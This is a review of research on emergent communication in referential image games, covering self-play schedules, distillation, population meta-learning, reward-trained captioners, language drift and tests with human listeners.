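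Self-play may also help by giving the listener more to read. Keeping the speaker fixed slightly improved the listener's success with the expert. A fixed speaker can't change its language, so self-play then works as extra listening practice on machine-written captions. Lee and colleagues also got some of their best translation results with a fixed speaker. Lowe and colleagues suggest that fixing the speaker reduces language drift, and both explanations could be right. They added a version that fixes the speaker only half the time because the pair with a fixed speaker did poorly in self-play.

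The differences between schedules were small, apart from the poor result for a single block of captions, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the ranking would carry over to other tasks. In *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) reached similar overall conclusions in symbolic games without any special schedule. However, their agents played a round with themselves after every round with an expert, which amounts to alternating in very small steps.

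Lovering and Pavlick tested whether an agent that had only listened to an expert could learn to speak by playing both roles itself. With objects that had three properties of ten types each, the agents succeeded as speakers in 94% to 100% of rounds after this self-play, depending on the kind of network, compared with about 20% for untrained agents. With everyday concepts described by 597 attributes, they succeeded in only 43% to 49%. The expert in this second game chose its words to rule out the distractors, so it rarely used attributes that many objects share, and a listener had little chance to learn them. Self-play also made the agents worse at the role they had trained for, lowering their success as listeners to the expert from 95% to 87% with one kind of network and from 98% to 87% with the other. The same side effect appeared after each block of self-play in the image game, and here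 the constant return to the expert didn't fully prevent it.

### Fifty agents and one student

Even with 10,000 captions, supervised self-play can still produce many different codes. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents on the image game, varying only their random starting weights. The agents often disagreed about the same image, and they played slightly better with their own partners than with others, apparently because each pair had filled the gaps in its English in its own way.

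Lowe and colleagues used distillation to try to keep what the agents had in common and remove their private habits. In distillation, a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the predictions of the trained agents. If 40 of 50 listeners choose the photograph of a kitchen when they read a certain message, the student learns to prefer the kitchen. The alternative was to keep all 50 agents and let them vote, which takes 50 times as much computing at test time.

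The methods ranked in the same order with 1,000 captions as with 10,000. Supervised self-play beat supervised learning alone, the distilled student beat a single agent trained with supervised self-play by a clear margin, and the vote beat the student. Lowe and colleagues published these results as curves without exact values, so the ranking is more certain than the size of the gains.

Self-play's contribution to the student's advantage is also uncertain, because averaging many networks usually reduces errors even if the networks have never played a game. Isolating the effect of self-play would require a comparison with a student distilled from 50 listeners trained only on captions, but the supervised baseline was a single listener. Voting and distillation also cannot remove an error that most of the agents share. If nearly all of them have learned from the same captions to associate "dog"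 with grass, the student will learn that association too.

### Learning to adapt to many partners

Distillation teaches a student the average of its teachers' habits, whereas meta-learning trains it to pick up a new partner's habits quickly. Gupta, Lowe and colleagues (2019) tried meta-learning in a symbolic game in *Seeded self-play for language learning*. Their listener practised with speakers of many regular artificial languages and then had to learn a new one. It needed 60 examples to reach 95% success, compared with 150 for a listener with random starting weights. It needed only 20 if its practice partners had trained with supervised self-play. A listener that practised with only five languages overfit to them, and it took more than ten to do better than a listener with no practice. Unlike the distilled agent that had imitated 50 regular languages, this listener seems to have learned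 something about how such languages work.

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, moved the idea to photographs and English captions. They suspected that a fixed population gradually loses its variety because agents that keep playing together adopt the same conventions. Their population therefore grows during training. After a speaker and a listener have learned from human captions, the following steps repeat:

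1. Store the current speaker and listener in two collections of up to 200 agents each.
2. Train a "meta-listener" to adapt to all the stored speakers, and a "meta-speaker" to adapt to all the stored listeners, for 60 steps.
3. Let the newest speaker play for reward with the meta-listener, and the newest listener with the meta-speaker, for 80 steps.
4. Train the newest speaker and listener on human captions for 25 steps.

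The last two steps are another alternating schedule, but the partner now has experience with a whole population. The meta-listener's training error is

$$J_{\text{meta}}(\varphi)=\sum_{S}J_S^{\text{test}}\!\left(\varphi-\alpha\nabla_\varphi J_S^{\text{practice}}(\varphi)\right)$$

where φ stands for the meta-listener's weights, the sum runs over all stored speakers S, and α is the size of a learning step. The inner part takes one practice step with speaker S on some photographs. The outer part measures the error with the same speaker on other photographs after that step. The error is low if one step is enough to adapt to any of the speakers, even if the meta-listener isn't very good with any of them beforehand. At the end, both meta-agents train on the human captions once more.

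The game used the same ten candidates, 100-word vocabulary and 15-word message limit as before, with 7,000 COCO photographs and 5,000 captions. Gupta and colleagues compared the meta-speaker's messages for 1,000 new photographs with human captions. The table includes BLEU and a caption score from a separate network that compares a message with the photograph and a human caption.

| Training | BLEU | Caption score |
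|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| Meta-learning with a fixed population | 25.4 | 5.4 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 25.6 | 5.5 |
| Supervised self-play, one pair | 26.1 | 5.5 |
| Population with regular resets to caption-trained agents | 28.4 | 6.1 |
| Meta-learning with a growing population | 29.3 | 6.6 |

All the methods used the same captions, and those that included self-play produced messages closer to human captions than training on captions alone did. Self-play can therefore improve a speaker's English when there are few captions and the agents keep training on them, although training on reward alone had damaged it in the relay.

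The simpler population method, in which agents are occasionally reset to their state after learning from captions, also achieved most of the improvement over a single pair. The growing population added another 0.9 BLEU points. But BLEU may overstate the quality of the reset method's messages. For both photographs Gupta and colleagues use as illustrations, that method's speaker started well and then got stuck repeating "bed and bed" in one message and "road car" in the other. Two examples can't show how common this was, but a fluency test would have detected the repetition.

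The growing population also had the highest referential success in the main comparison. In a second experiment, the agents described English sentences in German. Supervised self-play raised BLEU from 20.8 to 21.7, and the growing population raised it to 25.2. Changing how the speaker chose its words also raised BLEU, without any new training. The caption-only speaker's counterpart in this game reached 22.4 when it searched for a more probable sentence instead of choosing one word at a time, and 24.6 when it drew each word at random from the 40 most probable.

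Gupta and colleagues also tested how well agents play with partners they hadn't trained with. They trained five pairs of meta-agents separately and let every speaker play with every listener. Success hardly fell when the speaker and listener came from different training runs, whereas agents trained with a fixed population did clearly better with their own partners. In another test, they replaced the blocks of caption training with a penalty for moving away from the caption-trained speaker, and success stayed about the same. Agents evidently need some continuing tie to human language, but it doesn't have to come from alternating blocks of caption training.

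Referential success alone is a poor measure of how well agents use English. When the other methods had only 2,000 captions to train on, agents trained purely by self-play, without any captions, had higher referential success than all of them, but a BLEU score of about zero.

### Games with people

Gupta and colleagues then tested the agents with 45 students. The students played 1,000 games as listeners with each artificial speaker, 400 games as speakers with each artificial listener, and 400 games with each other as a benchmark. They didn't know which agent they were playing with and never played with the same one twice in a row, so they couldn't learn an agent's private habits, such as consistently using the wrong word for an object. The meta-agents came closest to the success of human pairs, both as speakers and as listeners.

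This is better evidence of naturalness than BLEU because people had to act on the messages. But Gupta and colleagues filtered the human messages in ways that probably helped the artificial listeners. They tried each message on five other participants and kept it only if at least four of the games had the same outcome. They also required a BLEU score of at least 30 against the dataset's caption. A student who wrote "a puppy on a lawn" for a photograph captioned "a dog runs on the green grass" would have scored close to zero, although the description is good. The artificial listeners therefore played mostly with people who wrote like the COCO captioners they had learned English from.

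The filters don't affect the games in which people read the speakers' messages, so those results are more convincing. People found the target among random distractors more often with the meta-speaker's messages than with those of the other agents. These games don't show whether the participants found the messages fluent, or whether the messages were correct in details that the listener didn't need.

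### How hard is the game?

The 2020 experiment tested only a listener's understanding of English captions, and Lowe and colleagues left the evaluation of speakers to future work. No person read the speaker's messages, and the comparison of schedules included no measure of fluency. A speaker could send "dog dog grass" in every self-play round without necessarily lowering the listener's score with the expert, as long as the listener also kept reading human captions.

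The English itself was very limited. Words such as "a", "on", "with" and "the" take up part of a 100-word vocabulary, which leaves few names for the things in everyday photographs. If "frisbee" and "beach" are not among them, the caption "a dog catching a frisbee on the beach" loses two of its eight words. That is 25%, so the caption stays in the data with two gaps. "A collie catching a frisbee on the beach" might lose three words, or 37.5%, and drop out altogether. The filter thus removes the captions that depend most on specific words, which are often the ones that a listener would need to tell similar photographs apart. (Some of the messages that Gupta and colleagues print contain "roller-skates", which is hard to reconcile with the 100-word vocabulary they report.)

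The missing words seldom matter when the nine distractors are random. "A dog catching a something" is enough if no other candidate shows a dog. Gupta and colleagues found that their listener made mistakes when the distractors contained objects similar to those in the target. Their speaker also described a black bear crossing a road as a black dog, which matters only if a distractor shows a dog.

The agents were still far from solving even this game. Gupta and colleagues also trained and tested agents on Flickr8k, a smaller collection of captioned photographs. Pairs trained only on captions succeeded 65.3% of the time, and the meta-agents 78.9%. Meta-agents trained on COCO succeeded on Flickr8k 70.2% of the time, still more often than the caption-only pairs trained on Flickr8k itself.

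These percentages are easier to judge against the simple code in which a message only names the group that the target belongs to. With G equally large groups and ten random candidates, a pair that uses this code succeeds with probability

$$\frac{G}{10}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)^{10}\right]$$

A pair that divided the images into ten groups, with a one-word label for each and no misunderstandings, would score 65%. With 19 groups, it would score 79%. The caption-only agents, whose messages could be up to 15 English words long, did about as well as the pair with ten labels. Meta-learning across a growing population raised their performance to about that of the pair with 19.

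## Descriptions tested on human listeners

Lowe and colleagues did not test their speakers on human listeners. In the same year, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman gave human listeners messages from 14 speakers in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020). Seven of the speakers were captioning networks that had also been trained for reward, and four of these did worse with people than a captioner that had never played the game.

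### What people can do with true captions

The pictures came from Abstract Scenes, a collection of about 10,000 cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, with things like bears, tents and hats. Each scene had about six captions written by people. Lazaridou and colleagues preferred cartoons because captions of the same photograph tend to repeat the same point, whereas these captions mention different characters and actions. They assembled 1,000 easy pairs of scenes and 1,000 difficult pairs, in which the two scenes were more alike. Every round had one distractor, so random guessing would succeed half the time.

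Before any network was tested, people played both roles, with the speaker limited to sending one of the target's existing captions. When the speaker couldn't see the distractor and had to pick a caption at random, the listener found the target in 92% of easy rounds and 81% of difficult ones. When the speaker saw both scenes and chose the caption that best told them apart, success rose to 100% and 97%.

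All the captions were fluent and described the target, so the 16-point difference between 81% and 97% measures the value of choosing what to mention. A captioner with perfect English would probably still score about 81% on difficult pairs if it ignored the distractor.

The check reportedly used only 50 rounds per condition, so the 81% is uncertain by about 11 points either way. (Exactly 50 rounds cannot produce 81% or 97%, so the true count was probably different.) The lower benchmark is safer, because random captions also scored 81% in the main test, which had 400 human judgements per speaker.

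### Training a captioner for reward

All the network speakers used ResNet-50 to turn a picture into features. In the main experiment, each trained with a joint listener and received a reward of 1 when the listener chose the target and −1 when it didn't.

The reward-only speaker starts with no English. It sees both scenes, sends ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100 and learns with REINFORCE. The captioner learns only to predict human captions, using the same kind of loss as the speakers in the translation game. It sees only the target and has a vocabulary of 2,685 words.

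Reward finetuning trains the finished captioner further with REINFORCE. The speaker still receives only the target, because the captioner has no input for a second image. It can learn to mention what usually differs between scenes, but it can't compare the two images in a particular pair.

To limit language drift, a second version subtracts a penalty for moving away from the captioner:

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p_\theta}\left[r(m)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(m\mid t)\,\|\,p_0(m\mid t)\big)$$

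Here r is the reward for message m, t is the target, p_θ gives the speaker's current probabilities and p₀ those of the original captioner. The weight β was 0.1. The KL divergence is the average of log p_θ − log p₀ over the messages the speaker now sends, so it grows when the speaker gives high probability to wording that was unlikely under the captioner. For example, if the captioner gives a second "camping" straight after the first a probability of 0.0001 and the finetuned speaker gives it 0.9, that one word adds about 8 to the divergence. This lowers the reward by about 0.8, compared with a difference of 2 between winning and losing a round.

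Havrylov and Titov had introduced this penalty to image games in 2017, but with a text-only language model instead of the captioner. The penalty lowered their agents' success rate from 95.7% to 52.5% with 128 candidate images. A listener trained on human captions also scored 52.5% when given such captions, so the drop may largely reflect how little a typical caption helps among so many images. Using the captioner in the penalty should also discourage the speaker from applying words to the wrong things.

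Multi-task learning minimises the sum of a reward loss and a captioning loss, as in the translation game. Lazaridou and colleagues gave the captioning loss a weight λ of either 0.1 or 1. As in finetuning, the reward changes the same parameters that the speaker uses to produce English.

### Choosing among finished captions

The last two designs leave the captioner unchanged. It generates 20 captions for the target, and a second network, the reranker, chooses one. Only the reranker, which receives both scenes, learns from the reward. Learning is also easier, since the reranker chooses once from 20 sentences instead of from 2,685 words at every position.

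The product-of-experts reranker chooses caption m with a probability π that multiplies two scores:

$$\pi(m\mid t,d)\propto f(m\mid t,d)\;p_0(m\mid t)^{\lambda}$$

where d is the distractor. The first score, f, comes from comparing the words of the caption, regardless of their order, with a single vector that the reranker computes from both scenes. The second is the captioner's own probability for the caption. With λ = 0 the second score drops out, and the captioner's only influence is through the drafts it supplies.

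The noisy-channel reranker replaces f with an estimate, q, of how likely a listener is to choose the target after reading the caption:

$$\pi(m\mid t,d)\propto q(t\mid m)\;p_0(m\mid t)$$

It calculates q by scoring the caption against each scene separately and comparing the two scores.

This design closely follows the Rational Speech Acts model, a theory of how speakers choose informative descriptions by imagining a listener. Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference*, explain the theory with two pictures of buses, of which only the target shows a red one. A literal speaker, S₀, chooses at random among true descriptions. It calls the red bus "bus" half the time and "red bus" half the time, and always calls the other one "bus". The imagined listener, L₀, knows this and works backwards from the description, and the pragmatic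 speaker, S₁, favours descriptions that lead L₀ to the target:

$$L_0(t\mid m)=\frac{S_0(m\mid t)}{S_0(m\mid t)+S_0(m\mid d)},\qquad S_1(m\mid t)\propto S_0(m\mid t)\,L_0(t\mid m)^{\alpha}$$

The listener gives the red bus a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, after "bus" and a probability of 1 after "red bus". The pragmatic speaker therefore produces "red bus" three quarters of the time with α = 1, and more than 99% of the time with α = 5, the value Cohn-Gordon and colleagues used in their captioner.

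The noisy-channel formula is S₁ with α = 1, the captioner as S₀ and q as L₀. But the Rational Speech Acts model specifies the imagined listener in advance, while the noisy-channel speaker has to learn from the reward how its listener reacts.

Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, had already tested a reranker with a ready-made listener on Abstract Scenes. People found the target 81% of the time with the reranker's captions and 64% with a plain captioner's. When the two scenes differed in only one object, the rates were 68% and 53%. The speaker received a list of the objects and actions in each scene, so it didn't have to recognise anything. Andreas and Klein warned that a speaker that only maximises a model listener's score might produce sentences that work on the model but no longer resemble human language. They therefore also gave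 the captioner's probability a small weight in the ranking, and people rated the sentences 4.8 out of 5 for fluency, as high as the plain captioner's.

### Partners and people

Lazaridou and colleagues collected the human judgements in three sessions and mixed several speakers in each, so that participants wouldn't get used to one speaker's habits. They also tested the speakers with a fixed listener trained on human captions, which a program had selected because they shared few words with the distractor's captions. The table shows success on the difficult pairs.

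| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98% | – | 50% |
| Captioner | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Reward finetuning | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Reward finetuning, KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Multi-task, λ = 1 | 90% | 69% | 69% |
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 91% | 83% | 78% |
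| Noisy channel | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| Human caption, random | 74% | 72% | 81% |
| Human caption, selected by program | 73% | 82% | 87% |
| Human captions, product of experts | 88% | 85% | 93% |
| Human captions, noisy channel | 78% | 83% | 88% |

The reward-only speaker succeeded most often with its partner, but people who read its messages did no better than chance, unsurprisingly, because its symbols never had any connection with English. More worryingly, finetuning without the KL penalty raised success with the partner by five points but lowered success with people by 16. Adding the penalty recovered less than half of that loss. Multi-task learning raised success with the partner much further, to 94% and 90%, but people also did worse with it than with the plain captioner.

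Among the speakers that wrote their own captions, only the noisy-channel reranker did significantly better with human listeners than the captioner. It also did better than a random human caption. The product-of-experts rerankers were within three points of the captioner, a difference that could be due to chance with 400 judgements each.

This comparison puts finetuning at a disadvantage because the finetuned speakers never see the distractor, while both rerankers do. The results therefore don't establish how much of the rerankers' lead comes from leaving the captioner's weights unchanged. Not seeing the distractor can't explain why finetuning made the captioner worse, since the captioner didn't see it either, but the finetuned speakers and the captioner were tested on people in different sessions.

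The product-of-experts speaker with λ = 0 scored nine points higher than the noisy-channel speaker with its partner but five points lower with people, although both rerankers had the same drafts and pictures. This may be because the noisy-channel reranker has to score how well a caption fits each scene, while the other can learn any rule that connects a pair of scenes with a choice of words, including rules that make no sense to a person.

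Thirteen speakers, including a second captioner that scored 77% with people, played with all three kinds of listener. Across these speakers, the correlation between success with people and success with the fixed listener was 0.84, compared with −0.19 for the joint listener. The joint-listener scores in the first column of the table are therefore almost no help in identifying which speakers people understand.

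### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues divide language drift into three kinds. Lee and colleagues had measured the first two in their translation relay, calling them syntactic and semantic drift. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, credits the 2020 experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues with adding the third.

Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. For example, the speaker finetuned without a penalty described a camping scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Structural drift is measured by log p(m), the log-probability of the message under a language model that doesn't see the picture.

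Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to. For the same scene, the product-of-experts speaker with λ = 0 sent "the tent is in the tree", where "tree" stood for the ground. One measure of semantic drift is log p(m | t), the log-probability that a captioner assigns to the message given the target. Two simpler measures compare the message with the target's human captions. One counts the single words they share, and the other counts the three-word sequences.

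Pragmatic drift is a difference between what the speaker expects a message to convey and what a person takes from it. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate it by subtracting success with people from success with the joint listener. The gap is 48 points for the reward-only speaker and −3 for the noisy-channel speaker. The estimate is rough because it also depends on how well the joint listener understands English. The joint listener did seven points worse than people with random human captions, and a weak listener can make the estimate of drift too low.

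Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether the other measures predict human success by comparing, for each speaker, the scores of messages with which people won and those with which they lost.

| Measure | Kind of drift | Speakers for which it predicted human success |
|---|---|---|
| log p(m) | Structural | 3 of 9 |
| log p(m \| t) | Semantic | 0 of 9 |
| Shared words | Semantic | 6 of 9 |
| Shared three-word sequences | Semantic | 5 of 9 |

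Counting shared words, the crudest method, worked best, but it requires human captions of the same picture that the speaker describes. None of the four measures predicted human success for the noisy-channel speaker, which was the best speaker.

The measures are also a poor guide to which speakers people understand best. The noisy-channel speaker had a lower log p(m) than the plain captioner (−10.0 compared with −8.6), which suggests slight drift, but people understood the noisy-channel speaker better. For the camping scene, the captioner sent "mike is wearing a hat" and the noisy-channel speaker "jenny is wearing a funny hat". The second sentence is less probable mainly because it is more specific, and listeners often need specific sentences. Similarly, a multi-task speaker and a product-of-experts speaker both scored 0.78 for shared words, but people succeeded 71% of the time with one and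 78% with the other.

### "Mike has a hat"

Because the rerankers sometimes misuse words, their results can't show whether pragmatic drift occurs on its own. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore removed the captioner and let the product-of-experts reranker choose among captions that people had written for the target, so every message described the target in fluent English. They then let more parts of the two agents learn from the game.

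| Parts that learn, besides the listener's language network | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% |
| Reranker and speaker's vision network | 92% | 90% |
| Reranker and both vision networks | 96% | 88% |

The first version is the one that scored 93% with people in the main table. As the agents became freer to adapt to each other, they did better together, but people did worse with the same kind of message.

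In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes, so people had to guess, but the joint listener chose the target. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had come to mean something else to the speaker and joint listener, such as "Mike has a yellow hat" or "the darker picture". They compare this to a conceptual pact, a term the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced in 1996 for an agreement between two people in conversation about what to call something.

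Such a pact is easy to construct. Suppose that in both scenes Mike has a hat and Jenny is smiling, and that the target's captions mention both facts. The agents can use the sentence about the hat when the target is the darker scene and the sentence about Jenny when it is the brighter one. They then win every round, while a person, who can only guess, wins half the time. Training the vision networks for reward makes such pacts more likely because both networks can then learn to detect the same incidental property of the pictures.

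A fluency score can't detect the problem, because people wrote the sentences. Comparing the message with the target doesn't detect it either, because Mike does have a hat. If the distractor showed Mike bareheaded, the same sentence about the same target would let a person win every time. A measure based only on the text, or on the text and the target, has to give both rounds the same score, even though people can only guess in the original one.

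The pair's success doesn't expose vague messages, because the pact lets the pair win rounds that a listener relying on ordinary English would lose. Denamganaï proved for the reconstruction game that a pair's score can't show what its messages mean to an outsider, and here the messages themselves don't show it either. A measure that also took the distractor into account could flag "Mike has a hat", but it would have to predict which scene a person would choose, which would make it another listener.

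The partner's rise from 88% to 96% is far too large to be due to chance if the test used all 1,000 difficult pairs. The drop from 92% to 88% among people is less certain. If each version had 400 judgements, as in the main test, chance could just about explain it. The main conclusion doesn't depend on that drop, because the partner gained eight points and people gained none.

### A listener that doesn't adapt

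The obvious remedy is to keep the listener from adapting to the speaker during training. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers with the fixed listener, whose scores had closely tracked human success.

| Speaker | Trained with joint listener: fixed / people | Trained with fixed listener: fixed / people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward finetuning, KL penalty | 77% / 69% | 81% / 75% |
| Multi-task, λ = 0.1 | 71% / 71% | 80% / 68% |
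| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 81% / 81% | 93% / 86% |
| Noisy channel | 84% / 86% | 88% / 87% |

With the remedy, three of the four speakers did better with people, although the noisy-channel speaker gained only one point. The multi-task speaker lost three points with people, despite gaining nine with the fixed listener. It and the finetuned speaker still scored below the plain captioner's 78%.

The fixed listener's success rate also became a less accurate predictor of human success after the speakers were retrained with it. Before retraining, the listener and people had the same success rates, 71% with the multi-task speaker and 81% with the product-of-experts speaker. After retraining, the listener's rate was 12 points higher than people's with the multi-task speaker and seven points higher with the product-of-experts speaker. A fixed listener can't learn a new code, but a speaker can still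 learn to produce messages that the listener happens to interpret correctly and people don't.

*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) trained speakers to describe simple coloured shapes to a fixed listener that chose among three pictures. The speakers learned only from the listener's choices. The researchers then tested the speakers with other listeners, which had learned the same language from different examples. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues had taken a similar precaution in 2018, citing an earlier warning that a model may communicate better with itself than with others.

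| Speaker's vocabulary | Training listener, new pictures | Other listeners, new pictures | Share of words about shapes and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 words | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 words and word parts | 94% | 36% | 1% |

Random guessing would succeed 33% of the time. With the large vocabulary, the speaker learned a code for one particular listener that used almost no words for shapes or colours. It also succeeded on pictures not used in training, so it hadn't just memorised the training rounds.

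Wang and colleagues trace the failure to overconfidence. A listener that reads meaningless words should give each of the three pictures a probability of about a third. Theirs often gave one picture nearly all the probability, and the speaker learned which nonsense led to which choice. They tried replacing the single listener with the average of n separately trained ones:

$$L(t\mid m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_j(t\mid m)$$

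The listeners agree about ordinary descriptions but make different mistakes on nonsense, so a meaningless message rarely leads all of them to the target. As the group grew to 30, the gap between familiar and new listeners closed, and the share of words about shapes and colours rose to 48%. Switching off parts of one listener at random, which imitates a group with less computation, didn't help. About half of the speaker's words were still off topic, and no people took part. The speakers had also never learned from captions, so their failure was more extreme than in the 2020 experiment.

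Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, found another weakness in a game without images. The speaker summarises a passage, and a fixed listener uses the summary to answer a question. When the researchers penalised long summaries, the speaker dropped words like "the" and "of". Using a fixed listener kept the content words useful but didn't force the speaker to write grammatical sentences. A penalty that grew as the listener assigned the summary a lower probability preserved the grammar better, much as the language-model reward had in the relay.

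### Harder pictures and larger models

A single distractor is an easy test. With a success rate of 86%, people chose the wrong scene in about one round out of seven, because they were misled or had to guess. If they made this mistake independently for each of nine similar distractors, they would find the target only about 26% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because a vague message tends to fail against several distractors together, but 86% with one distractor is still a poor guide to success with ten candidates.

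Photographs also leave less room for choosing a good caption. In *Structural and functional learning for learning language use*, a 2019 workshop paper, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman tested similar speakers on cartoons and COCO photographs, with joint listeners only. On hard rounds, random human captions gave 72% success with the cartoons and 59% with the photographs. Reranking raised the captioner's success from 84% to 95% with cartoons and from 75% to 87% with photographs. The gains were similar, but no people took part, and success with a joint listener later failed to predict success with humans.

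A reranker also depends on the captioner for useful drafts. In Andreas and Klein's experiment, success with people rose from 66% with one draft to 75% with ten and 83% with 100, but barely improved with 1,000. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues avoided drafts by applying the Rational Speech Acts calculation to each letter as the captioner wrote. With ten similar candidates and a separately trained listener, success rose from 49% to 68%. In two thirds of the rounds that this method won and the plain captioner lost, the winning caption wasn't among the captioner's 50 most probable ones, so a reranker with 20 drafts would probably have missed most of these captions. Lazaridou and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with general language models, whose drafts may have little to do with the picture.

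Results from the small networks of 2020 are no longer a good guide to how training for reward changes a speaker's English. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, which is framed as an extension of the 2020 work, trained a speaker with 12 billion parameters in simulated games with a fixed listener. The speaker wrote four descriptions of each target, and the training favoured the shortest one that succeeded. With human listeners and four similar photographs, messages became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15%. Training for success alone made messages 7% longer over a game, and training for brevity alone reduced success with a simulated listener almost to chance.

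In these games, the speaker and the person formed pacts. People saw which picture was the target after each guess, so they could learn what a shortened description referred to. By the fourth description of a photograph, they responded 52% faster than to a speaker that didn't adapt. The 2020 listeners had no chance to learn what "Mike has a hat" meant to the pair.

Pacts are harder to form when both sides have to negotiate them in conversation. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), Zeng, Li, Brennan and colleagues paired people and vision-language models in every combination and had them match pictures of objects without obvious names. Across 356 dialogues, the models couldn't build up shared descriptions as smoothly as people do.

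## Games with many candidate images and many agents

The speakers that people could understand had all learned English first, and most played with ten candidates or fewer. Researchers who let agents develop their own code have made the game much larger, partly because they hope a harder game will lead to a better language. In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) increased the number of candidates and agents and the variety of the photographs.

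### Up to 1,024 candidates

Chaabouni and colleagues trained agents on games with 16 to 1,024 candidate photographs and ran every version ten times. The photographs came from ImageNet (1.4 million pictures) and CelebA (200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces). Both agents received each photograph as 2,048 features from a frozen vision network trained on ImageNet without labels. The speaker saw only the target and sent ten words from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about 10¹³ messages. The speaker learned by REINFORCE and the listener by supervision, since the program showed it the target after every round.

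Ordinary REINFORCE became unstable in the larger game. Average success in training was 98.9% with 20 candidates but 76.0% with 1,024, and the runs differed widely. The remedy was a penalty on rapid change:

$$L=L_{\text{reward}}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\bar\theta}\big),\qquad \bar\theta\leftarrow 0.99\,\bar\theta+0.01\,\theta$$

Here θ is the speaker's current weights and θ̄ is a moving average of its past weights. This penalty only keeps the speaker close to its own recent behavior, whereas the penalty of similar form in the cartoon game kept the captioner close to English. With β = 0.5, success rose to 99.8% with 20 candidates and 98.3% with 1,024.

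Agents trained with 64, 256 or 1,024 candidates all succeeded more than 99.7% of the time when the test had 16 candidates. When the test had 1,024, they succeeded 87.4%, 93.3% and 96.1% of the time, respectively. Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, found the same pattern with a listener that learned only from winning and losing. In a test with 4,096 ImageNet candidates, agents trained with 16 candidates succeeded 39% of the time and those trained with 1,024 succeeded 97% of the time.

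If a message names only the group a picture belongs to, about 750 equally large groups are enough to win 99% of rounds with 16 candidates, so finer distinctions barely raise the win rate. With 1,024 candidates, the same win rate requires about 51,000 groups. This difference helps to explain the improvement.

Having many candidates does not obviously push agents towards human words. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and a speaker that always named the right one would win only 63% of rounds with 1,024 candidates. The agents' 96% success rate corresponds to sorting images into more than 12,000 groups. They therefore had to convey a lot of detail that a class name leaves out, and the game did not require them to convey the class as well.

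The codes also worked much less well on other kinds of pictures. When Chaabouni and colleagues tested the ImageNet agents on CelebA faces, average success fell from 96% to 37%. One pair scored 28% and another 68%, although their ImageNet scores differed by only 0.23 points. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, so every code partly carried over.

### Teaching the code to a new listener

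Chaabouni and colleagues also tested whether a code was useful outside the game that produced it. Their measure, "ease and transfer learning", is how fast and how well new listeners learn another task from the code. The researchers keep up to five trained speakers unchanged and collect their messages. Three new listeners, which start with random weights, then train on these messages for 10,000 steps. The task is to pick the target from 4,096 candidates, identify the person in the photograph, judge 40 attributes such as eyeglasses, or reconstruct the picture.

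The table shows the results for CelebA, together with topographic similarity, which is high when similar pictures get similar messages.

| Candidates in training | Success on new pictures | New listener: 4,096 candidates | New listener: identity | New listener: attributes | Topographic similarity, image features | Topographic similarity, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.5% | 56.3% | 15.5% | 87.0% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
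| 64 | 80.2% | 66.5% | 23.1% | 87.9% | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 85.0% | 76.6% | 33.7% | 88.8% | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 89.0% | 83.6% | 44.0% | 90.1% | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Topographic similarity hardly changed while success rose by almost 15 points. Its correlation with success was 0.08 for CelebA and 0.09 for ImageNet, neither significantly different from zero. New listeners' performance on their tasks had a correlation with success above 0.90. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that synonyms or unlabeled features, such as the shape of a forehead, may have kept topographic similarity low.

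Some of the new measure's advantage is to be expected, since picking a target from 4,096 candidates is a larger version of the original game and the two scores should rise together. The attribute scores are also inflated because many attributes are rare. About 98% of the faces aren't bald, so always answering "not bald" would be about as accurate as the new listeners, who judged baldness correctly 98.0% to 98.4% of the time. The identity task is more informative because it differs from the game and guessing would almost never succeed.

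Training a new listener on the messages can also reveal information that is easy to miss by eye. Chaabouni and colleagues saw hair colour and makeup in the reconstructed faces, but not smiles. A new listener could still tell from the messages whether a person was smiling with 84% accuracy. Guessing would be right about half the time, because about half of the faces smile.

Ease and transfer learning is a broad test of informativeness, but it can't detect whether a code resembles a human language, because a new listener starts without any words and would learn the code just as easily if its words were swapped.

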